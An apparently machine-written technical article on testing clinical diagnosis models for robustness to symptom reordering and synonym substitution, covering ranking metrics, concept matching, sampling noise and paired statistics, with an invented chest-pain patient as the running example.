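# Symptom reordering and synonym substitution as robustness tests for clinical text classifiers

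## Diagnosis from text and the idea of an invariance test

Symptom reordering and synonym substitution test a model that suggests diagnoses from a written description of a patient. In reordering, the tester lists the same symptoms in a different sequence. In substitution, the tester replaces a term with a synonym, such as "breathlessness" with "dyspnea". Neither change alters the patient's illness, so the model's suggestions should stay much the same. If they don't, the tester has found a weakness that the model's accuracy on ordinary cases would not reveal.

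A clinical text classifier is a model that scores a set of diagnoses or other labels from text about a patient. The text can be two lines typed by the patient, an exam question or a hospital note of several pages. For testing, evaluators divide the text into findings. A finding is one clinical fact, such as a symptom, sign or test result, recorded as present or denied, together with its modifiers. The model outputs a diagnosis ranking, which lists the candidate diagnoses from most to least likely.

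One invented patient will serve as the example throughout:

> A 58-year-old has crushing chest pain, sweating, nausea and breathlessness, and no fever.

The example has four findings present and one denied, and "crushing" describes the chest pain. Most doctors would think first of a myocardial infarction (a heart attack). They might also consider pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) and aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery), but as less likely.

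### Where the ranking comes from

Models produce such a ranking in quite different ways, and the differences decide what a tester can measure.

The older approach uses an encoder, a neural network that processes a whole passage at once and represents each word using the words on both sides of it. ClinicalBERT is the standard medical example. In *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019) took the general-purpose encoder BERT, and a version of it already trained on biomedical papers, and trained both further on about 2 million hospital notes. This adapts the network to clinical language but does not train it to diagnose. They tested it on tasks such as identifying medical terms and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For diagnosis, developers add an output layer and fine-tune the whole network on patient records labelled with diagnoses.

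Sadi, Khan and Saber (2024), in *Automatic Differential Diagnosis using Transformer-Based Multi-Label Sequence Classification*, did this for 49 diseases with four encoders, one of them from the ClinicalBERT family. Their software puts a marker at the start of the patient's text, and the encoder computes a vector for the marker based on all the text that follows. Two small layers turn this vector into 49 numbers, one per disease, and the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), maps each number to a score between 0 and 1. The differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor would still consider, consists of every disease that scores at least 0.5. Sorting all 49 scores gives a full ranking. Because the sigmoid is applied to each disease separately, the scores need not add up to one, so a heart attack can score 0.97 while an embolism scores 0.95.

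Many encoders also accept at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), though *BioClinical ModernBERT* (Sounack, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a newer model trained for clinical text, accepts 8,192. If the software cuts off a long note at the limit, moving a finding to the end can remove it from the input.

A language model instead predicts the next token of a text. To get a ranking from it, a tester can write out the case, add a lettered list of candidate diagnoses, and compare the probabilities the model gives each letter as the next token. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) uses the logarithm of that probability as the score. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) does much the same with five options, A to E, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the example patient gets 0.60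 for myocardial infarction, 0.25 for pulmonary embolism and 0.15 for aortic dissection. The margin, which is the difference in score between the first and second diagnosis, is 0.35, or about 0.88 on the logarithmic scale.

These scores rank only the diagnoses offered, so they don't capture any other diagnosis the model would have given. A model may also favour a particular letter or position, as Liao and colleagues warn. Alkaeed and colleagues therefore keep the options in the same order throughout and edit only the case description.

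The third way, and the closest to how people use a chatbot, is to ask a language model to list likely diagnoses. A diagnosis's rank is its position in the list. There is usually no score, so there is no margin, and someone has to decide whether "heart attack" in one list and "acute MI" in another are the same entry. The list can also change when the input has not been edited, because the software usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that if the software always takes the most probable token, hardware and implementation can still cause variation. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) uses a shorter version of the task, asking only for the single most likely diagnosis.

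### Robust to what?

Write x for the original text, f(x) for the ranking the model gives it, and T for an edit, so that T(x) is the edited text. The model is robust if

f(T(x)) = f(x) for every T in the family 𝒯,

where each edit in 𝒯 is meaning-preserving: it leaves every clinically relevant fact unchanged. Here is the example patient after one reordering:

> A 58-year-old has nausea, breathlessness, crushing chest pain and sweating, and no fever.

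"Crushing" has travelled with the chest pain. "No fever" has stayed at the end, because in "no fever, nausea, breathlessness" the "no" could seem to cover the nausea too. And here is the patient with two medical synonyms, "diaphoresis" for sweating and "dyspnea" for breathlessness:

> A 58-year-old has crushing chest pain, diaphoresis, nausea and dyspnea, and no fever.

Four findings can be listed in 24 orders, and two of them have two names each, which makes 24 × 4 = 96 texts including the original. Ten findings have over 3.6 million orders even without synonyms, so testers run only a sample of the possible texts. A single edit that changes the ranking is enough to refute the claim above, but the claim remains unproven even if a thousand edits leave the ranking unchanged. A ranking that survives reordering and synonym substitution separately may still change when both are applied to the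 same text.

The more serious difficulty is choosing 𝒯, which researchers do differently. Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021), in *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, wrote sixteen kinds of edit, seven to characters and nine to words. These include synonyms and word order, but also typing errors, deleted words and negated sentences, and the last two can change the facts. Moradi and colleagues checked samples of the riskier edits by hand and corrected the label where necessary. Alkaeed and colleagues have ten kinds of rewrite, including expanding abbreviations, turning clinical language into lay language and switching active sentences to passive, but not typing errors. Even edits with the same name can differ. The word-order edit of Moradi and colleagues scrambles neighbouring words and can turn "the Treatment Plan" into "the Plan Treatment", whereas symptom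 reordering moves whole findings and leaves the grammar intact. A model could easily pass one test and fail the other, so calling a model robust means little without naming the family of edits.

The equals sign also needs a definition. It could mean the same first diagnosis, the same full ranking, or the same scores within a tolerance. In *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, Wu, E and Chen (2026) use a tolerance for tabular patient data. They require |f(x′) − f(x)| < ε, where x′ is the edited record, f gives a risk score and ε is 0.05. Measuring how much a whole ranking changes is a separate problem.

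### Invariance tests and directional tests

The idea of checking a program by comparing two of its answers comes from software engineering, where testers often have no practical way to find out whether a program's output is right. They call this the oracle problem. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way around it. For example, it is hard to check whether a program has found the shortest route between two points in a large network. But if the connections run both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so a program that gives two different distances has a fault. Another example in the paper is a reordering test, in which swapping two rows in a system of linear equations, along with the matching entries on the right-hand side, must leave the solution unchanged.

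Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought this to language models with CheckList, a method and software tool for testing a model purely through its inputs and outputs. A CheckList user fills in a grid. The rows are abilities, such as handling negation, synonyms or the order of events, and the columns are types of test. One column holds small sets of simple examples with known answers. The other two compare answers:

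- An invariance test edits what should not matter and expects the output to stay the same. For a model that judges whether a tweet about an airline is positive or negative, changing the name of the city should make no difference.
- A directional test edits what should matter and expects the output to change in a stated direction. Adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the verdict more positive.

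Neither comparison needs a correct answer for the original text. This is convenient for tweets but matters more in medicine. *What Do You See in this Patient?* (van Aken, Herrmann and Löser, 2021) adapts the approach to models that predict diagnoses from hospital notes. It observes that a record shows only one of the many courses a patient's care could have taken, and it examines how the predictions change without comparing them to the recorded diagnosis.

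We can prove that swapping the rows of a system of equations doesn't change its solution, but deciding that an edit shouldn't change a diagnosis takes clinical judgement, and people can disagree about it. Wu and colleagues include a test on heart disease data in which changing the patient's sex should not change the prediction. Yet sex is a recognised risk factor for heart disease, and van Aken and colleagues, who edit the patient's age, gender and ethnicity, stress that these can be real risk factors as well as sources of bias. I would not count a prediction that changes with the patient's sex as a fault without further argument.

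CheckList's invariance tests are also too loose for clinical text, because their edits need to preserve only the label, not the facts. Zheng and colleagues illustrate synonym replacement with a film review in which "The movie is good" becomes "The movie is excellent". This edit is acceptable for sentiment classification because both sentences are positive, but "excellent" is stronger than "good". The medical equivalent would be changing "chest pain" to "severe chest pain". Heart attack might well remain the top diagnosis, but the edit would have added a fact.

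For the directional test, Wu and colleagues write f(φ(x)) ≥ f(x) − ε, where φ is an edit that should raise the score, or at least not lower it by more than a small tolerance ε. With the example patient, a tester could replace "no fever" with "a fever of 39 °C and a cough with green sputum" and expect the score for pneumonia not to fall. Deleting "no fever" is a different edit because, as Liao and colleagues stress, removing a denied finding makes it unavailable to the model without asserting that it is present. The tester also has to specify which diagnosis the expected direction applies to, since the same finding can support one disease and count against another.

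Invariance and directional tests should be used together because a model that answered "myocardial infarction" for every patient would pass every invariance test, but would fail a directional test in which fever and cough should raise the predicted probability of pneumonia.

### The data and the steps of a test

Most of the patients in these tests come from a few public datasets. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and the version that Sounack and colleagues list has 14,366 of them. MedMCQA is a similar collection from Indian medical entrance exams. DDXPlus contains about 1.3 million synthetic patients, covers 49 diseases, and stores each patient as answers to questions about symptoms and history. Sadi and colleagues had to convert these answers into sentences before an encoder could use them. MIMIC is a set of databases of de-identified records from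 a hospital in Boston, and its notes are closer to everyday clinical writing than the other sources.

The effect of an edit depends on the data. A DDXPlus patient is already a list of separate findings, so reordering them is easy. Findings in a hospital note are harder to reorder because the note has sections and a narrative, and each finding depends on the sentences around it. The number of correct answers also varies. An exam question has one, while admissions in the MIMIC task in *This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (2022) have 11 diagnoses on average. That task has 48,745 admission notes and 1,266 possible diagnoses. If an edit swaps the two top-ranked diagnoses, both may be correct.

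For any kind of data, the tester first picks a case and edits it, for example by making the version with "diaphoresis" and "dyspnea". The tester then checks that the edit has kept the meaning. Chen and colleagues could skip this check because algebra guaranteed that their row swaps were valid, but there is no such guarantee for edits to language. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), which catalogues 191 relations for testing language software, identifies false alarms as a major remaining problem. An edit that inadvertently changes a fact causes a false alarm, because the output changes without any error by the model.

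Then the tester runs the model on both texts with the same instructions, settings and answer options, listed in the same order. If the model samples its words at random, the tester also runs the original several times to measure the repeat-run baseline, the rate at which the top-ranked diagnosis changes when nobody has edited the text. The tester then compares the rankings, most simply by checking for a flip, a change in the top-ranked diagnosis.

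Interpreting the result is the last step and takes the most judgement. Suppose pulmonary embolism ranks above myocardial infarction only in the version with the medical terms. The model may handle "dyspnea" differently from "breathlessness", or the two diagnoses may have been so close that almost any change would have swapped them. With a free list, the swap may simply be due to chance. If the ranking holds, the tester knows that one edit made no difference for one patient, and still has 94 of the 96 versions to run.

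## Measuring how far a diagnosis ranking moves

A flip shows that the first place on the list has changed hands, and nothing more. Other measures take in the top few diagnoses, the whole order or the scores behind it, and they can give very different results for the same pair of outputs. Take the 58-year-old with chest pain again. Suppose a model scores five diagnoses before and after the tester replaces "sweating" and "breathlessness" with "diaphoresis" and "dyspnea". These numbers are invented:

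| Diagnosis | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.46 | 1 | 0.34 | 2 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.24 | 2 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Acid reflux | 0.16 | 3 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Pneumonia | 0.09 | 4 | 0.06 | 5 |
| Panic attack | 0.05 | 5 | 0.09 | 4 |

### Measures of order

The top diagnosis has changed, so this pair counts as a flip. Over n pairs of original and edited texts,

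flip rate = (1/n) Σ 1[top(f(xᵢ)) ≠ top(f(T(xᵢ)))],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. A heart attack that slips to second place and one that vanishes from the list both add one flip.

Top-k overlap is the number of diagnoses that appear in the top k both before and after the edit, divided by k. Order within the top k does not affect it. Here the same three diagnoses lead the list before and after the edit, so the top-3 overlap is 1. The top-4 overlap is 3/4 because panic attack has replaced pneumonia in fourth place.

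To track one diagnosis, testers use its reciprocal rank, which is 1/r for a diagnosis in place r and usually 0 if the diagnosis is missing. When heart attack drops from first to second, its reciprocal rank falls from 1 to 1/2, a change of −0.5. Panic attack also moves one place, from fifth to fourth, but its reciprocal rank rises by only 0.05.

Kendall's tau covers the whole order. It compares concordant pairs, which stand in the same order in both rankings, with discordant pairs, which have swapped. *SPENCE* (2026), a paper on models that write database queries, uses it in this sense. With C concordant and D discordant pairs and no ties,

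τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Five diagnoses make ten pairs. Two have swapped order (heart attack with embolism, pneumonia with panic attack), so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, on a scale from −1 for a reversed list to 1 for an identical one. The swap at the bottom lowers τ as much as the swap at the top. Tau also can't compare lists that share only some items, a limit of the familiar rank correlations that Corsi and Urbano (2024) point out in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*. This is a problem because a language model that writes its own list of diagnoses will often drop one and add another.

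Rank-biased overlap (RBO), which comes from research on search engines, handles such lists and gives more weight to the top. It averages the top-d overlap, A_d, over every depth d:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A_d, summed over d = 1, 2, 3, …

The persistence p lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the chance that a reader who has looked at one entry goes on to the next. A small p puts nearly all the weight on the first few places. Since a real list ends, testers usually report the extrapolated version, which assumes that the overlap at the last visible depth continues indefinitely. If the software instead stops summing at the fifth place, two identical lists score only 0.41 at p = 0.9.

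In the example, the overlap is 0 at depth 1, 3/4 at depth 4 and 1 at every other depth. The extrapolated RBO therefore loses all the weight at depth 1, which is 1 − p, and a quarter of the weight at depth 4. At p = 0.9 the loss is 0.1 + 0.018, and RBO is 0.88. At p = 0.5 the loss is 0.5 + 0.016, and RBO is 0.48. Both values come from the same two rankings, so an RBO reported without its p is hard to interpret.

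Tied scores also need a rule, especially if the model rates its confidence on a short scale. Breaking ties by a fixed criterion such as alphabetical order puts tied items in the same order in both lists, which makes the lists look more alike than they are. Corsi and Urbano saw this when they ordered search results by document number. One of their remedies is to average over all possible orders of the tied items.

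### Measures of score

The distance between two sets of scores can be large when the order has not changed at all, and tiny when it has. If the scores add up to one, the total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes:

TV = ½ Σ |p_d − q_d| = ½ (0.12 + 0.12 + 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.04) = 0.16,

where p_d and q_d are the scores of diagnosis d before and after the edit. This has a plain meaning. No group of diagnoses has gained or lost more than 16 percentage points between them, and embolism and panic attack together have gained exactly that.

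The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2:

JS = ½ Σ p_d log(p_d/m_d) + ½ Σ q_d log(q_d/m_d).

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1. Its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance. Here the divergence is 0.02 and the distance 0.15, so comparing two papers requires knowing which measure each one reports. Both measures require probability distributions, but an encoder's sigmoid scores need not add up to one. Rescaling them so that they do would hide an edit that lowered every score by the same proportion.

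### Which decision each measure suits

| Measure | Result in the invented example | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | Yes | Software shows or acts on one diagnosis |
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | A doctor considers everything on a short list |
| Change in reciprocal rank, heart attack | −0.5 | One diagnosis must stay near the top |
| Kendall's tau | 0.6 | Staff work through a fixed list in order |
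| Extrapolated RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.88 | A reader usually goes far down the list |
| Extrapolated RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.48 | A reader often stops after one or two entries |
| Total variation | 0.16 | A score above a threshold triggers a test |

How much the edit matters depends on how the ranking is used. The swap makes no difference to a doctor who would investigate both heart attack and embolism anyway, but a triage program that sends the patient down the pathway for the first diagnosis now sends them down a different one. If a hospital ordered a lung scan whenever embolism scored above 0.30, the rise from 0.24 to 0.36 would trigger a scan even if heart attack had stayed first. For that hospital, the embolism score would be more informative than any summary of all five scores.

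Testers should choose the metric before the experiment, because once they have seen the results, they could truthfully report the example as either a perfect top-3 overlap or a flip rate of 100%.

### Many variants of one case

Most testers make several variants of each case, which calls for a summary per case. Alkaeed and colleagues define three. Write V(x) for the set of checked variants of the original text x, M(x) for the model's top answer and C(x) for the score of that answer. Variation sensitivity is the share of variants that change the answer:

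MVS(x) = (1/|V(x)|) Σ 1[M(x) ≠ M(x′)], summed over the variants x′ in V(x).

Confidence variation is the average change in the top score:

ΔC(x) = (1/|V(x)|) Σ |C(x) − C(x′)|.

Worst-case instability uses the correct answer. Let s equal 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong. Then

WCI(x) = max s − min s, taken over x and all its variants.

It equals 1 if the model is right on at least one version of the case and wrong on at least one other, and 0 otherwise.

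Each of the three measures has a weakness. In the example, ΔC is |0.46 − 0.36| = 0.10, but 0.46 is the score for heart attack and 0.36 is the score for embolism. If the two diagnoses had exchanged scores, ΔC would be 0 even though the top diagnosis had changed. Worst-case instability does not count changes from one wrong answer to another. If the patient had an aortic dissection, it would stay at 0 despite the flip from heart attack to embolism. Variation sensitivity would count that flip, but it uses the original wording as the reference, and there is often no reason to trust the original more than its variants. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the share of paraphrases that receive the most common answer. If seven of ten paraphrases give heart attack, two embolism and one reflux, the share is 0.7.

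Worst-case figures also grow with the number of variants. If each variant independently has a 5% chance of changing the answer, the chance of at least one change is 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% over ten variants and 64% over twenty, even though the model is equally stable in both tests. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the reliability gap as the share of questions a model gets right in at least one wording minus the share it gets right in every wording. Adding wordings can widen this gap but cannot narrow it.

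Real variants are not independent, so the growth is usually slower than in this calculation. One model in the experiments of Alkaeed and colleagues had an average sensitivity of 0.07 and a worst-case instability of 20.20% on the same questions, with about nine variants each. If changes had occurred independently at that rate, nearly half of the questions would have had at least one changed answer. Part of the difference arises because worst-case instability excludes changes from one wrong answer to another. The rest is probably because changes are concentrated in the same few questions. Worst-case figures are comparable only when they use the same number and kinds of variants.

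### When two names are one diagnosis

Software can match the candidate diagnoses by letter or code when the tester supplies them. If the model writes its own list, the tester must decide which names mean the same diagnosis, and every measure of order depends on that decision.

In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a patient's account and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then questioned or disputed the answer over three turns without adding any clinical information, and the researchers counted how often the leading diagnosis changed. To compare diagnosis names, their software first looks up each one in the UMLS and accepts a link to a concept only if the confidence is above 0.85. Two names linked to the same concept count as the same diagnosis. For names that don't link, such as "Pyogenic hepatic abscesses due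 to Fusobacterium species", the software uses CODER, an encoder trained on UMLS synonyms, and counts two names as a match if the cosine distance between their vectors is below 0.15.

Comparing those leftover names as plain text would have raised GPT-5.6 Luna's change rate by 22.2 percentage points on DiagnosisArena, a collection of long and difficult case reports, and by 4.5 points on MedQA, the licensing exam questions. For the other eight models, it would have changed the rate by at most 2.6 points on either dataset. A model that varies its phrasing and writes long, specific names would therefore look unstable compared with one that repeats a stock term, and the two could be ranked in the wrong order.

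Concept matching also makes mistakes. Manoranjan and colleagues chose their encoder and threshold using only 17 hand-made pairs of names. "Myocardial infarction" and "heart attack" are 0.148 apart under CODER and only just match. "Carpal tunnel syndrome" and "cubital tunnel syndrome", which affect different nerves, are 0.115 apart and would match wrongly, so the UMLS lookup comes first. Conversely, "acute kidney injury" and the same injury with its cause added are 0.203 apart and would count as a change. In a sample of 30 pairs of names from GPT-5.6 Luna's answers, the threshold separated rewordings from real changes without an error. This is reassuring for that model on that dataset, but anyone testing another model should also read a sample of matches and non-matches.

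*Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) addresses a related problem in explaining a classifier's output. It compares ranked lists of the words in a patient's text that most influenced a prediction, rather than lists of diagnoses. In one example, a patient with a rash feels "really sick" and is "worried", and the edited version changes these to "real sickly" and "alarmed". Both lists begin with "rash" and "body", in opposite orders, followed by "worried" in one and "alarmed" in the other. The Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in both lists, treats "worried" and "alarmed" as unrelated and gives 0.40. Burger gives partial credit based on how close the replaced words are in meaning, which raises the index to 0.64.

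Giving synonyms partial credit can reverse a conclusion. Burger built edits designed to disturb the explanations and counted an edit as successful if it pushed the similarity of the two lists below a threshold. On his symptom data, at a threshold of 50%, this credit cut the success rate under the Jaccard index from 98% to 8%, so most of the apparent instability came from the measure. Under RBO with p = 0.5, the success rate stayed at 24%.

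Partial credit suits words better than diagnoses, though. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes have similar names but different treatments. Manoranjan and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the CODER distance of two diseases and the similarity of their symptoms (0.05 on MedQA and 0.08 on DiagnosisArena). For diagnoses, a yes-or-no match on the concept is safer. For words, Burger also tried yes-or-no matching with a thesaurus, but it corrected the Jaccard figures less than partial credit did. Averaged over his thresholds, the success rate fell from 64% to 28% with yes-or-no matching and to 8% with partial credit.

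Sometimes the model names no diagnosis. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) counts a flip if only one of the two runs ends in a diagnosis, and agreement if neither does. This rule is reasonable, but a model that never gave a diagnosis would have a flip rate of zero, so the share of unanswered cases should be reported with the flip rate.

### Sampling noise and small margins

Suppose a model that samples its words answers "heart attack" in 80% of runs on the original text and "embolism" in the other 20%. Two runs on this text disagree with probability 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32, which is the repeat-run baseline. If a tester ran the original and edited texts once each for many such cases and found a flip rate of 32%, they would have no evidence that the edits had any effect.

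Subtracting the baseline helps, but it can mislead. If an edit lowers the share of "heart attack" answers from 80% to 60%, the original and edited runs disagree 44% of the time, which is 12 points above the baseline. An edit that raises the share to 100% changes it by the same 20 points, yet the runs disagree only 20% of the time, which is 12 points below the baseline. It is better to run both texts repeatedly and compare the shares of each answer, for instance by total variation, which is 0.2 in both cases. Five runs per text are too few to judge a single case, because the number of "heart attack" answers would differ about two times in three even if the edit had no effect. The tester therefore needs to know how much two batches of runs on the original text differ from each other.

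Manoranjan and colleagues repeated each conversation five times and added a control in which the patient accepts the diagnosis and asks only practical questions. The control measures the combined drift from sampling and the extra turns. For Llama-3.1-8B, the Jensen-Shannon distance between the first and last lists was 0.15 in the control and 0.76 when the patient voiced doubt without naming another disease. Even in the control, Mistral-7B gave up 56.5% of the leading diagnoses to which it had assigned the highest confidence.

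*Hallucinations Live in Variance* instead requires greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable next token, and states that this removes sampling noise entirely. Given the hardware effects that Zheng and colleagues noted, running the originals a second time is still an easy check. A greedy test also misses the extra variation that patients will see if their chatbot samples its answers.

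Even with no randomness, a very small change in the scores can cause a flip. If two diagnoses score 0.41 and 0.39, moving 0.015 from the first to the second reverses their order, with a total variation of 0.015. If they score 0.70 and 0.20, an edit can move 0.18 from the first to the second without changing the order. In general, a flip requires a total variation of at least half the original margin. That margin is 0.22 in the heart attack example, so the flip required a total variation of at least 0.11.

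A model's flip rate therefore depends on both how many close cases the dataset contains and how much the edits change the scores. Testers can distinguish these effects by reporting the average change in score and listing flips separately for small and large margins. Small-margin flips still matter if the software shows only one diagnosis, because the patient gets a different answer however close the scores were.

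Margins are harder to interpret if the score is the probability of a diagnosis's name. In *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, Hirosawa (2026) scored lists of ten diagnoses for 392 published cases. Each score measured how predictable the diagnosis's name was after the case description, averaged over the tokens in the name. He warns that this score depends on the length of the name, on how common its words are and on whether they also occur in the case. A diagnosis that physicians had confirmed as correct ranked above all the incorrect ones in only about a quarter of the lists that contained it. The length of a name can't explain a change in score between the original and the edited text, because the name stays the same, but shared words can. For example, replacing "high blood pressure" with its synonym "hypertension" adds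 a word to the case that also occurs in "pulmonary hypertension", and could raise that diagnosis for no clinical reason.

### Level accuracy and paired statistics

Many evaluations report only accuracy before and after the edits, which can hide most of the changes in the model's diagnoses. Suppose a classifier gets 140 of 200 cases right. After the edit, it gets 18 of those 140 wrong and 16 of the other 60 right. Accuracy falls from 70% to 69%, but 34 cases (17%) have switched between right and wrong. If the classifier also replaces one wrong diagnosis with another in 10 cases, 44 diagnoses have changed, and the flip rate is 22%.

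Faghih and colleagues found this pattern in 13 language models on general knowledge and mathematics questions, none of them medical. They used greedy decoding and automatically checked paraphrases, and compared the majority result over all the wordings of a question with the result for the original wording. On one set of factual questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 52.3% with the original wording and 52.7% by majority, yet the two results differed for 16.5% of the questions. Some of these differences were between a wrong answer and no answer, which doesn't affect accuracy. Faghih and colleagues therefore also report the share of originally correct answers that become wrong and the share of originally wrong answers that become correct. In the invented example, these are 18/140 = 13% and 16/60 = 27%.

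A significance test can also miss the movement. The exact McNemar test, which Manoranjan and colleagues use to compare conditions, uses only the cases whose outcome differs and tests whether they split evenly between the two directions. A split of 18 to 16 gives p = 0.86, so there is no sign that the edit made the classifier less accurate. This result isn't evidence of stability, because 34 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

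All these comparisons require the same cases on both sides. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of triage advice from language models, drops cases in which the edit changed its clinicians' majority verdict, then recalculates the original accuracy on the remaining cases. The second step is easy to forget. Suppose a model scores 70% on all the original cases, 78% on the originals that remain, and 72% on their edited versions. The edit lowered accuracy by 6 points, but using the full set as the baseline would show a gain of 2 points.

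The statistics should also group the variants of a case together. With 200 cases, ten variants each and a flip rate of 10%, treating the 2,000 pairs as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.3 points. But if the flips all come from 20 cases that change under every variant, there are effectively only 200 independent observations, and the margin of error is about 4.2 points. Hirosawa handles the same problem with a bootstrap that draws whole cases at random with replacement, keeps all the candidate diagnoses for each case, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times to see how much the result varies. A robustness test would keep each original together with all its variants and repeat runs. To compare two models, Alkaeed and colleagues use a paired permutation test on the per-case figures. It randomly exchanges the two models' results within each case, repeats this 100,000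 times, and counts how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the observed one.

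## Reordering findings within one text

Reordering only preserves the meaning of a text if each finding keeps its own meaning when it moves. Most of the work therefore goes into deciding which words must travel together. Here is a longer description of the example patient:

> A 58-year-old man has had crushing chest pain since 6 a.m. It spreads to his left arm. He is sweating and nauseous. He has no fever or cough.

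The tester starts by dividing the text into findings and wording each one so that it makes sense on its own. "Crushing", "since 6 a.m." and the spread to the left arm all describe the pain, so they stay with it, and the pronoun "it" disappears. The single "no" covers both fever and cough, so each of them gets its own "no". This gives five findings:

- crushing chest pain since 6 a.m., spreading to the left arm
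- sweating
- nausea
- no fever
- no cough

The tester then changes the order and repairs the grammar:

> A 58-year-old man has no cough. He is nauseous. He has had crushing chest pain since 6 a.m., spreading to his left arm. He has no fever. He is sweating.

A careless program might cut "no fever or cough" at the "or", which leaves "no fever" and "cough" as separate pieces. After shuffling, the text could read:

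> A 58-year-old man has a cough, nausea, crushing chest pain and sweating, and no fever.

In the reordered text, the patient has a cough that he originally denied, so a rise in the ranking of pneumonia would not be a robustness failure. This mistake is easy to make because doctors often list denied symptoms together, as in "denies fever, chills, cough or weight loss". Pronouns cause a similar problem. If "It spreads to his left arm" is moved after "He is nauseous", the reader can't tell what spreads.

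Repairing the grammar of a reordered text also changes its wording. The tester should therefore apply the same repair to the text in its original order and compare the two repaired versions. If the classifier gives the repaired text in the original order a different diagnosis than the patient's own text, the rewording caused that change.

Papers use "shuffling" for reordering pieces of text of very different sizes. Shuffling words, as Moradi and colleagues do, can separate "no" from "fever". Symptoms in a list can usually go in any order. Sentences are harder to move because many depend on their neighbours through pronouns or words such as "then" and "however". Moving a whole block, such as the physical examination or the laboratory results, keeps its contents intact but can put a finding hundreds of words from where it was. A model's prediction may stay the same when two neighbouring symptoms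 are swapped but change when the most useful test result moves from the end of a long note to the beginning.

### Choosing which orders to run

Five findings have 5! = 120 possible orders, so testing all of them on 200 patients would take 24,000 runs. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* presents evidence over several turns and uses up to four new orders per case. Its software first shuffles findings within each clinical stage, and shuffles across stages only if that produces too few orders. A fixed random seed lets other researchers reproduce the orders. Cases with more orders get no extra weight in the average.

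Four orders are enough to estimate an average over many patients, but they give little information about any one patient. Suppose 10% of the possible orders would change a patient's top diagnosis. Four random orders would miss all of them about 66% of the time, and twenty would miss them about 12% of the time.

Testers can also choose orders deliberately. The five rotations of a list (ABCDE, BCDEA and so on) put every finding in every position exactly once, which helps show whether the result depends on which finding comes first. A complete reversal changes the relative order of every pair. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) compares reversal with random shuffling, but it reorders the images in MRI scans, not text. GPT-5.4 had flip rates of 22% and 28% on two types of scan after reversal, compared with 14% and 19%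 after shuffling. For Qwen3-VL-32B on one type of scan, shuffling caused more flips than reversal, so neither test can replace the other. The paper also repeats the random shuffle with three seeds and reports both the mean and the worst result, which would be good practice for text as well.

### When the order carries meaning

Sometimes the order of findings is part of the clinical information. Surgeons traditionally learn that appendicitis tends to cause pain first and vomiting later, while vomiting first makes a stomach infection more likely. Swapping the two in "abdominal pain, then vomiting" therefore changes the history. Even without "then", a reader may assume that events are listed in the order they happened. If the text gives times, as in "pain since 6 a.m." and "vomiting since noon", the findings can be reordered without changing the history.

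The first position in a note often carries meaning too, because doctors and nurses usually begin with the chief complaint, the main reason the patient came. The first two questions of the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level urgency scale used by most US emergency departments, depend on the chief complaint and the initial vital signs (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*). If a tester moves the mention of a sore ankle to the front of a note about chest pain, a reader could reasonably think that the patient came about the ankle. To avoid this, the tester can keep the chief complaint first or label it so that readers can identify it in any position.

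Order can also imply a cause. "She took ibuprofen for a week and vomited blood" suggests that the drug, which can damage the stomach, caused the bleeding. "She vomited blood and took ibuprofen for a week" suggests that she took it afterwards. A reordering test should therefore move these two facts together as one finding. To check whether the model's output reflects the difference, the tester can swap them in a directional test.

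### Why models react to order

Nearly all the language models and encoders in these tests are Transformers, neural networks that represent each token as a vector and repeatedly update it with information from other tokens. In simplified form, the update for token i is

Σ α_ij v_j, summed over the tokens j,

where v_j carries the content of token j and the weight α_ij, called attention, depends on how well the two tokens match. A sum comes out the same in any order. If every token can draw on every other, this calculation alone treats a text as an unordered collection of words and can't tell "no fever, cough" from "no cough, fever". Developers therefore add position encodings, which make the calculation depend on where each token stands. As *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) notes, the Transformer has no other built-in mechanism for order. The encodings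 are essential for reading language, but they also mean that moving "nausea" from third to fifth place changes the model's internal numbers when the patient's illness is the same.

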